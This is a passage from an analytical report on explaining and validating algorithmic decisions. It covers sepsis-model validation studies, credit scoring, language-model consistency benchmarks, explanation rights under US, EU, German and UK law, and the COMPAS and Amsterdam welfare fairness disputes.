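*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. It found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). At the study's alert threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, according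 to Patient Safety Solutions. At those rates, in 1,000 stays with 70 cases of sepsis, the model would catch 23 cases, miss 47 and raise about 158 false alarms.

Epic disputed the study. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes that he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The Michigan team also excluded scores that the model produced after a clinician had already intervened. The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so a high score for a patient who is already on antibiotics may count as a correct prediction even though the doctor learns nothing new from it.

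*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs from external validations also varied widely, from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, built from decision trees, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, starting when it went live. The old version kept running in the background for comparison. The new version performed better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time an outside test broadly supported its figures.

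| Health system | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's alert threshold. At Michigan, a threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its flags were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients.

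The AUC also depends on what counts as one prediction. The figures in the table treat a whole hospital encounter as one case. Michigan's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75 when the researchers instead tested whether each score, recalculated every 15 minutes, predicted sepsis in the next four hours. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The model also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that hour without a blood count, and the study left them out. A reliability explanation for nurses should mention this prominently, because they might otherwise be reassured by the absence of an alert.

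All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so the study can't show how it performs without tuning. The study also wasn't designed to show whether the alerts save lives, which would need a randomised trial. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Outcomes nobody observes

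Hospitals eventually find out what happened to most of their patients, but a lender has no outcomes for the people it refused. In ordinary business, it would know only that 80 of the 600 people it approved in group A had defaulted. Of the 400 it refused, anywhere from none to all might have defaulted, so the best it could say is:

0/80 = 0% ≤ sensitivity ≤ 400/480 = 83%  
520/920 = 57% ≤ specificity ≤ 520/520 = 100%

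More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow these ranges. The usual figures can also mislead, because an AUC calculated on approved borrowers measures only how well the formula ranks people who passed.

The most dependable remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random. Suppose the lender approves 50 of the 400 and 15 of them default. It can then estimate that 30% of the 400 would have defaulted, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which puts sensitivity between 46% and 68%. At the profits and losses given above, these approvals cost the lender 42,500. Random checks are cheaper for the DWP, because checking a benefit claim costs much less than making a bad loan.

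Other remedies are cheaper but depend on assumptions. The lender could check whether refused applicants repaid loans from someone else, but this covers only people whom another lender approved, perhaps on different terms. It could also assume that refused applicants would behave like approved ones with similar files. This is reasonable for someone who scored 59 but much less so for someone who scored 30, because nobody with a score of 30 ever got a loan.

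If loan officers can overrule the formula and receive applicants at random, the lender can also compare strict officers with lenient ones. Suppose a strict officer approves 500 of 1,000 applicants and 50 default, while a lenient one approves 600 of 1,000 and 80 default. If the lenient officer approved everyone the strict one would have, the extra 100 borrowers account for the extra 30 defaults. The lender can then estimate a 30% default rate for applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve, but learns nothing about those both would refuse.

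Using a system can also change the outcomes that people later test it against. In the sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have prompted some of these orders and so made the model look more accurate. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, which makes a large distortion less likely.

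### Right once or right every time

The lender's formula always gives the same score for the same file, but a language model can answer the same question differently on different tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

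For a question that a model got right c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is:

[c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3)] / [6 × 5 × 4 × 3]

With five right answers out of six, single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four tries picked at random from those six are all right is only 33%. Multiplying the four variants' chances together gives the probability of getting all 16 tries right. The last column below shows what that probability would be if every try had the same independent risk of failure.

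| Model | Single-try accuracy | All 16 tries right | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models scored much higher than the figures in the last column because their failures were concentrated in certain questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only some of the time. If a model misreads a loan applicant's file only some of the time, running it again may expose the mistake, but this won't help if it misreads the file every time, because its answers will look consistent.

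About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in visual perception, and in 40% of the failures (counting each model and question once) the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Such errors matter to a lender that uses a model to read scanned bank statements, because an applicant would lose 15 points if the model counted two missed payments instead of one. More reasoning helped a lot with mathematical and algorithmic questions but very little with vision.

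The researchers kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary office work. Individual human volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, and nobody tested whether they would do so 16 times in a row.

### Strong results on simulated patients

AI systems now also do very well on some tasks that are hard for professionals. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

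In the benchmark described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the system starts with a few sentences about a patient and has to ask questions and order tests. A language model with the full case file answers, and reveals a finding only if the system asks for it. If the system orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the language model makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" had revealed which tests were irrelevant. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the language model's answers found problems with only eight. Another model grades the diagnosis. The researchers kept the 56 newest of the 304 journal cases out of development, partly to check that models hadn't just memorised published cases.

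This test is much more realistic than a multiple-choice exam, and the system's lead over individual physicians is large. But the journal chose these cases because they were puzzling, so they are a poor guide to how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the comparison didn't include teams of specialists or measure patients' health. Microsoft plans a prospective study at a Boston hospital, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

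### Model cards and system cards

Developers often publish reliability figures in model cards, which Huang and Grote describe as short documents that set out a model's performance and the value judgments behind its design and testing. AI companies publish system cards for their major models. A system card is usually longer than a model card and covers a whole product, including its safeguards and the tests its developer ran before release.

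A useful card for the lender's formula would include the following:

- **Purpose:** personal loans to people with a regular income, and not business loans.
- **Errors:** sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 65% in group A, and the 55% of recent migrants who would have repaid but whom the formula would refuse.
- **Calibration:** 18% of borrowers with scores from 60 to 69 defaulted, against a prediction of 10%.
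- **Definition:** a default means a payment more than 30 days late.
- **Unknown:** how refused applicants would behave today, since the lender ran its experiment only once.

The definition is easy to leave out, but the dispute over Epic's fact sheet was largely about what counted as sepsis. Cards are also limited because the developer writes them before knowing who will use the model and for what. A company that releases a general-purpose language model can't report how often the model misreads a particular bank's loan files, so the bank has to measure that itself.

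### A good record and a single refusal

Even a complete and honest record doesn't show whether the woman who scored 51 would have repaid, though some philosophers argue that a good enough record can replace reasons. If she belongs to group A, she can learn that 280 of the 400 people refused would have repaid, but not whether she is one of them. She also can't determine her own risk from the records, because she belongs to many groups at once. Suppose that 25% of refused applicants with scores from 50 to 54 would default, 35% of those with one missed payment, and 28% of those with three years at their address. All three figures could be correct, and the records don't show which one the lender should apply to her.

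Huang and Grote point out that developers and the organisations using a model have to show that it is reliable, whereas a person who contests a decision has to find the error in it herself. The records won't help her much. For example, she couldn't tell from the default rates for every band that a missed payment in her file belongs to somebody else.

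## Courts and regulators: which explanation the law requires

How much the refused applicant can find out about her own case depends partly on what the law requires the lender to tell her. Court cases are useful evidence because they show people relying on explanations in disputes and judges deciding whether those explanations were good enough. So far, legislators and judges have concentrated on reasons. Several rules also call for an outline of the mechanism, but hardly any entitle a refused applicant to figures on how reliable the system is or how it treats different groups.

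### Principal reasons in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has given refused credit applicants in the US a right to reasons since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Saying only that the applicant missed the pass mark ("you scored 51 and needed 60") or fell short of internal standards is not enough. According to the official commentary on the regulation, a lender with a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must include every principal reason, even one the applicant would find odd. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

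Lenders usually produce these notices from reason codes, which are stock phrases attached to features. Software compares the applicant's points for each feature with a benchmark, sorts the shortfalls by size and prints the phrases for the largest. Suppose the benchmark is the average for applicants who only just passed, which is 45 points for income, −6 for missed payments and 2 for years at their address. The refused applicant got 40, −15 and 6. She is 9 points behind on missed payments and 5 behind on income, so her notice would list missed payments first and then income.

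The commentary also allows other methods that produce results substantially similar to those from this benchmark or from a comparison with all applicants, so lenders have a good deal of freedom.

Regulation B requires a reason explanation and none of the other three types. The notice doesn't have to include the weights, the default figures or the approval rates, or tell the applicant what income would have been enough. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report also has to name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. With the notice and the report, she could discover that the missed payment belongs to somebody else.

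The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that these duties have no exception for models too complex to explain. A circular interprets the law without adding to it, and the bureau can withdraw its guidance at any time, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025. The duty to give reasons comes from the act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on guidance.

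Colorado tried to go further with the original version of its AI act, passed in 2024, which would also have made lenders, employers and others disclose how much a system had contributed to an adverse decision and what kinds of data it had used. The legislature postponed that version in 2025, before it took effect.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The most important European judgment on explaining automated decisions is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the company now known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

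The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Austria's data protection authority ordered a credit company to give this information to CK, a woman it had assessed. The company objected that this would reveal a trade secret, but a federal court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the law. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data were weighted equally. When CK tried to have the ruling enforced, the City of Vienna refused on the ground that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing more since the ruling.

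CK took the city to court, and the Vienna judges noticed that the explanation didn't match the refusal. According to the information she had received, her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't pay €10 a month.

The judges appointed an expert, who proposed that the company disclose at least CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the law required this much disclosure.

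The Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that the law requires a faithful explanation. If the company had reported one assessment and used another, it would have to explain how it arrived at the one it used.

The court also held that a company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But the complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. A lender that uses a neural network therefore still has to explain its decision, and sending the applicant the network's weights wouldn't be enough. The invented lender's formula is so short that a letter showing the calculation with the applicant's own figures would probably meet the duty.

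For assessments like CK's, the Court of Justice said the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result. But it presented this as one option and didn't say which data a company should vary. A lender could still tell the applicant about the effect of income and leave out the missed payment. The same article partly makes up for this by also giving people access to their data so that they can check it. Huang and Grote's remedy for errors in the data is therefore already partly available in the EU, though the applicant has to know that she can ask.

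The judgment states that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The release isn't binding, but even without it, a list of features would hardly explain a procedure.

This is mainly a reason explanation with some mechanism in it. The Court of Justice reasoned that people need the information to express their view of a decision and contest it. An applicant can do both without knowing the approval rates or how many borrowers defaulted, and the judgment doesn't require either. The GDPR also entitles her to learn the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which nobody had asked the court about. That is an impact explanation limited to her own case.

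### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't permit such a blanket rule. A company that wants to keep something secret has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted.

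Under this arrangement, the applicant gets a short account that she can follow, and a judge who has the formula can test whether the account is true. For the invented lender, the judge could do this by hand in a few minutes. For a neural network, the judge would need an expert and access to the model, and the expert would have to choose among methods that may give different results.

The ruling could also lose some of its force if the EU changes the GDPR. Amendments proposed in November 2025 were still under negotiation, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

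### The four SCHUFA judgments

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplies scores to banks, shops and phone companies, which then decide whether to accept a customer. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how banks used to refer refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that the decision was the bank's. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if the score largely determines whether someone gets a contract. But customers couldn't easily prove that it did, because they couldn't see how the bank made its decisions.

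On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on four claims against SCHUFA. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the written judgments that each claimant had received a letter in 2023 listing the scores SCHUFA had sent out over the previous year. Alongside the scores, it gave a rating level, a probability that the person would meet their obligations, and a risk rating for each type of data, including past payment defaults, recent credit activity, the amount of credit in use and the length of the credit history. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA produced these figures.

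The invented lender could write a similar letter, rating the applicant's risk as medium for income and residence and high for payment record. She would learn that her payment record looked bad, but not whether it had lowered her score by 15 points or by 2.

The court held that if a score was decisive, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another. Rijo reports that the court rejected SCHUFA's general claim that such an explanation would reveal a protected algorithm. SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden, which had ruled for the claimants in October 2025, now has to hear the cases again and examine each score separately. The claimants also have to rewrite two of their requests because the judges found them too vague. SCHUFA calculates a "base score" only for consumers themselves. The judges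 doubted whether the right covers this score, presumably because no company uses it to make decisions.

The court made the claimants' task easier in one respect. If a company refuses a contract soon after SCHUFA has sent it a score, courts should presume that the score was the cause. Hubrig welcomes this but criticises the other half of the ruling, under which only people who have suffered a disadvantage can demand the deeper explanation. In her view, this turns a right to understand and control how one's data is used into a way of limiting damage afterwards.

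The court's condition makes sense if people need explanations only to contest decisions, since there is nothing to contest before a refusal. It makes less sense for recourse. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year could use the weightings now, but under this ruling she can't get them until she has been refused.

SCHUFA's method has become simpler. According to a presentation by Blasek (2025), the old system used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores, and over 100 of those criteria were partly difficult to explain. Since spring 2026 SCHUFA has been moving to a score with twelve criteria, though Hubrig doubts its transparency. According to Blasek, SCHUFA dates its transparency drive to 2022, before the first European ruling, so the courts may not have prompted the change.

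### Germany's new credit rules

A German act that took effect on 20 November 2026 changed the law again. It implements the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive. According to iff (2026), a Hamburg research institute on financial services, the directive extends consumer credit rules to loans under €200 and places more emphasis on automated credit checks. The act also contains a separate German rule on scoring.

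That rule, as printed in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), requires anyone who calculates such a score to tell the person on request, in clear and simple language, which data and criteria went into it, the relative weight of the most influential criteria, and who received the score. The text does not require that the person was refused first, so the mortgage applicant who wants to prepare may now have the right that the Federal Court of Justice denied her under the GDPR.

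The company must also disclose the *Aussagekraft* of the particular score, roughly how informative it is. This is a rare legal duty to give an individual a reliability explanation. The act doesn't define the term, and a company could try to satisfy the duty by saying only that scores are estimates. It would be more useful for the invented lender to disclose that 18% of borrowers with scores from 60 to 69 defaulted, compared with the 10% it had predicted.

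The act bans some features from credit scores instead of requiring anyone to explain them. Scores may no longer use a person's age, sex, name or address data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or data from social networks. If the invented lender were in Germany, it might therefore have to stop using years at an address. That feature caused most of the gap between recent migrants and other applicants, so the ban could help the migrants more than any explanation of the formula. In return, the act allows more automated decisions based on such scores than the GDPR otherwise would, though people can contest them and have a human decide.

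According to the Bundesgesetzblatt, a lender that rejects someone because of information from a credit bureau must also tell them so without delay and disclose what the bureau reported, the database it came from and the categories of data considered. If a consumer loan involves an automated credit check, the applicant can ask for a human to step in and then demand a clear explanation of the check, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the lender's decision. It is unclear from the act whether "risks" covers mistakes as well as threats to privacy.

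### Britain's lighter rules

Britain relaxed its restrictions in February 2026, and organisations may now make most significant decisions about people by software alone, with stricter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. People can still ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment but don't have to follow it.

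These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. If an employer wrongly classes a tool as "decision support", candidates the tool rejects may never hear that they have a right to an explanation. In 2026, the ICO consulted on draft guidance about the new rules.

### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The EU AI Act covers some of these cases and, as Sovrano and colleagues describe, requires different kinds of explanation for different people. The provider of a high-risk system must document its design, logic, parameters and performance, and must give deployers, the organisations that use the system, instructions on its capabilities and limits. Under Article 86, deployers owe the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. For the lender, most of the explanation of the mechanism would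 therefore be in files for regulators, and its loan officers would learn where the model fails, but the applicant would receive only reasons.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated refusals. The article mainly adds a right to an explanation when a person makes the decision based on a system's output. A loan officer who follows a score of 51 would have to explain how the score affected the decision.

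European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date. Amendments that year postponed the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready.

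It is debatable whether the amendments also postponed Article 86. The law firm note *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (Steptoe, 2026) explains that they leave the start date of any duty they don't specifically address unchanged. Article 86 is in a later chapter than the main rules for high-risk systems, so on this reading it has applied since August 2026. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, and since the Article 86 right exists only for those systems, it might not apply until then. A cautious lender would assume that it already applies.

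The table compares what each rule entitles an individual to learn.

| Rule | Mechanism | Reasons | Social impact | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | No | Principal reasons | No | No |
| GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet | In outline | Enough to contest the decision | Consequences for the individual only | No |
| German scoring rule | Weighting of the most influential criteria | Data and criteria used | No | How much the score can tell |
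| German consumer credit rule | Logic of the automated check | Explanation of the check; on refusal, the categories of data considered | No | Possibly, under "risks" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Role of the system | Main elements of the decision | No | No |
| UK rules since 2026 | Logic, on request | Information about the decision | Consequences for the individual only | No |

None of these rules requires a lender to give the approval rates of 60% and 42% to an applicant who asks why she was refused. Discrimination law may force a lender to produce such figures in a lawsuit, and a few other rules, such as New York City's on hiring software, require companies to publish them.

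### Scoring explanation methods against the law

A lender that knows its duties must still choose a method for explaining its model. To help with this choice, Sovrano and colleagues rated ten methods against the AI Act. They started with 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept the methods cited in at least ten surveys. For each duty in the Act, a legal expert on the team worked out who should receive the explanation, what it should cover and when it should be given. The team then marked properties such as faithfulness and stability as mandatory, desirable or unspecified for that duty. They combined these marks with ratings of each method from 1 to 5 to produce a compliance score between 0 and 1.

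The ratings for three of the methods show what a lender would have to trade. DiCE is a program that searches for counterfactuals.

| Method | Names only features that matter | Names all features that matter | Gives similar answers in similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (exact version) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 |

DiCE's rating of 1 for stability is awkward because counterfactuals are the only form of explanation that the Court of Justice specifically suggested. The program starts its search at random, so two nearly identical applicants may get different advice, as may one applicant on different days. The advice could be true each time, but a lender could rerun the program until the advice mentioned income instead of the missed payment. A judge who saw only the final letter would have no reason to suspect this.

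Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores only compare the ten methods with one another and don't prove compliance. The scheme also covers how methods extract information from a model, but not how that information is presented. Presentation matters a great deal under the Court of Justice's test, because an exact but unreadable explanation fails it. A set of SHAP values might get a high compliance score even if the applicant can't understand what the three numbers mean.

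Shanklin and colleagues found similar gaps in the American rules on refusal notices. In both legal systems, a lender can more easily find out which methods are clearly unsuitable than which one is required.

### The people who never sue

Most people who lose a phone contract worth €10 a month find another phone company, but CK went to the data protection authority and then through several courts. More than five years after she won in 2019, she was still waiting to learn what the company would have to tell her. The Court of Justice interpreted the law and left the outcome to the judges in Vienna. Another Austrian dispute, over a credit check that a mail-order company made in April 2019, was before the Supreme Administrative Court in June 2026, according to the legal database gesetzefinden.at (2026).

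People who challenge a score in court are probably not typical. They have to know that a score played a part, suspect that something is wrong with it, and have the money or stubbornness to continue. Someone who receives a false but convincing explanation has little reason to sue, so the worst explanations may be the least likely to reach a judge. The problem in CK's case came to light because the explanation so obviously contradicted the refusal. If the company had wrongly told her that her score was poor because of her age, she might have believed it.

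Judgments therefore can't show how often companies give false explanations, or how many people have accepted one. They also don't show whether an explanation that satisfies a judge makes sense to the person who gets it, because nobody in these cases tested that. A data protection authority could find out more cheaply than a court by drawing a few hundred refusals at random, recalculating the scores, comparing them with the letters, and telephoning the applicants to ask what they thought the letters meant.

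## Where explanations of the same system conflict

Different kinds of explanation of the same system may conflict because one is false, but accurate explanations can conflict too. The best-known example is COMPAS, commercial software that scores American defendants on how likely they are to reoffend.

### Two accurate accounts of COMPAS

The non-profit newsroom ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where the courts mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. Its 2016 *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their records over the following two years. The scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated 5 or more as a flag, meaning a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted a new arrest as reoffending.

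| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend: low score / flagged | 990 / 805 | 1,139 / 349 |
| Reoffended: low score / flagged | 532 / 1,369 | 461 / 505 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the score biased because, among people who didn't reoffend, it flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score was about equally predictive for both races, since roughly six in ten flagged people in each group reoffended. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who use the score, but that defendants wrongly labeled as future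 criminals see it differently.

Northpointe was giving a reliability explanation and ProPublica an impact explanation, and both can be right. Suppose a score works equally well in two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates of reoffending. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 35% of those who reoffend.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
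| Correctly flagged (65% of them) | 325 | 260 |
| Wrongly flagged (40% of all flags) | 217 | 173 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 217/500 = 43% | 173/600 = 29% |

The same steps give a general formula. Let p be the base rate, FNR the false negative rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend. The score correctly flags a fraction p(1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

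FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for predicted probabilities. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect score that correctly flags anyone can't have the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate in both groups. A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but it would have to accept a difference in PPV, the false negative rate or both. To lower the first group's false positive rate from 43% to 29%, the score could miss 57% of the people who reoffend instead of 35%. Alternatively, its flags could be right 69% of the time in that group, but then a flag would mean a higher risk for one group than for the other.

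The formula reproduces ProPublica's figures. If Black defendants had had the white base rate, with their PPV and false negative rate unchanged, their false positive rate would have been 27% instead of 45%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for most of the gap. The gap can still be harmful. And because the data record arrests, the difference in base rates doesn't show that the two groups behave differently. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of that difference comes from policing.

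ProPublica made a mistake in its data, but correcting it doesn't settle the dispute. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change after the correction, because the first is calculated only from people who didn't reoffend and the second only from those who did. The PPV is calculated from both groups, so with the error rates unchanged, the corrected base rate would lower it from 61% to about 52% for all defendants together. The mistake therefore affected the kind of figure Northpointe relied on more than the kind ProPublica emphasised.

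Which error matters more depends on what a flag leads to. If it keeps someone in jail before trial, a false positive jails an innocent person for weeks. If it gets someone a place in drug treatment, the people the score misses may have more to complain about than those it wrongly flags.

### A secret formula

ProPublica also made a claim about what drives the scores. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, it found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tested this claim by trying to reconstruct part of the formula.

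Northpointe's documentation describes a weighted sum in which each year of age lowers the score by the same amount. If so, people with no criminal history should have the lowest score for their age, and a chart of the lowest scores against age should be a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found that the line bends, with each year lowering the general reoffending score (before its conversion to the 1-to-10 scale) by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that. Once they subtracted this age effect, the score no longer clearly depended on race.

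One objection to ProPublica's analysis is that it wrongly assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published regression in fact sorted people into three age bands. The objection still has some force, because if the Black defendants within a band were younger on average, the regression could have attributed an effect of age to race.

Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction is a conjecture, because they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse that feed into the scores, and only the developer can check their result. Publishing the formula would have let anyone look up the weight on age, but it would not have ended the argument about error rates. A model that uses only age is as easy to understand as a model can be, yet by ProPublica's measure it is as unfair as COMPAS.

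The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the secrecy of COMPAS in State v. Loomis (2016). Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence from a judge who had seen his COMPAS scores. He argued that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy while Northpointe kept its method secret, that the scores described groups rather than him, and that they took his gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It noted that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and the public records behind the scores. It held that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also receive written warnings, including that the developer doesn't disclose how it weighs the factors and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores rate minority offenders as high-risk too often.

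The court thus gave judges cautions about reliability and impact instead of an explanation of the mechanism. For Loomis, these are a poor substitute. A judge who is warned that scores may be too high for some groups still doesn't know whether this one is too high, and a defendant who confirms that his answers are right still can't check how the score was calculated. Wrong inputs are also a danger. Rudin and colleagues cite documented cases of people who received wrong COMPAS scores because of mistakes in their criminal histories and had no way to correct them after the decision.

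### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam's Smart Check was much more open than COMPAS. The city designed it to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model readable as a set of charts, with 15 features such as assets and earlier benefits. The city gave journalists its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual applicants' data, so they sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version.

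| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

Three of the rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation, so this is the same problem as in COMPAS. The city decided to equalise the figures in the second row because it thought every group should carry the same burden of needless investigations. It gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city hadn't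 tried to correct.

The formula rules out removing every gap at once, but some gaps can be reduced by giving up accuracy. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed and says that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. Suppose the city had ignored a random 35% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. It would have flagged about 34% of non-Dutch applicants, close to the Dutch figure, and their false positive rate would have fallen from 44% to 29%. The share of wrong flags would have stayed at 33%. No row of the table would have got worse, but the city would have missed many more of the applications it was looking for and treated people differently by nationality.

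Several reviewers approved the project, including the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, according to an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. In response, the city dropped age and some other features but continued the project.

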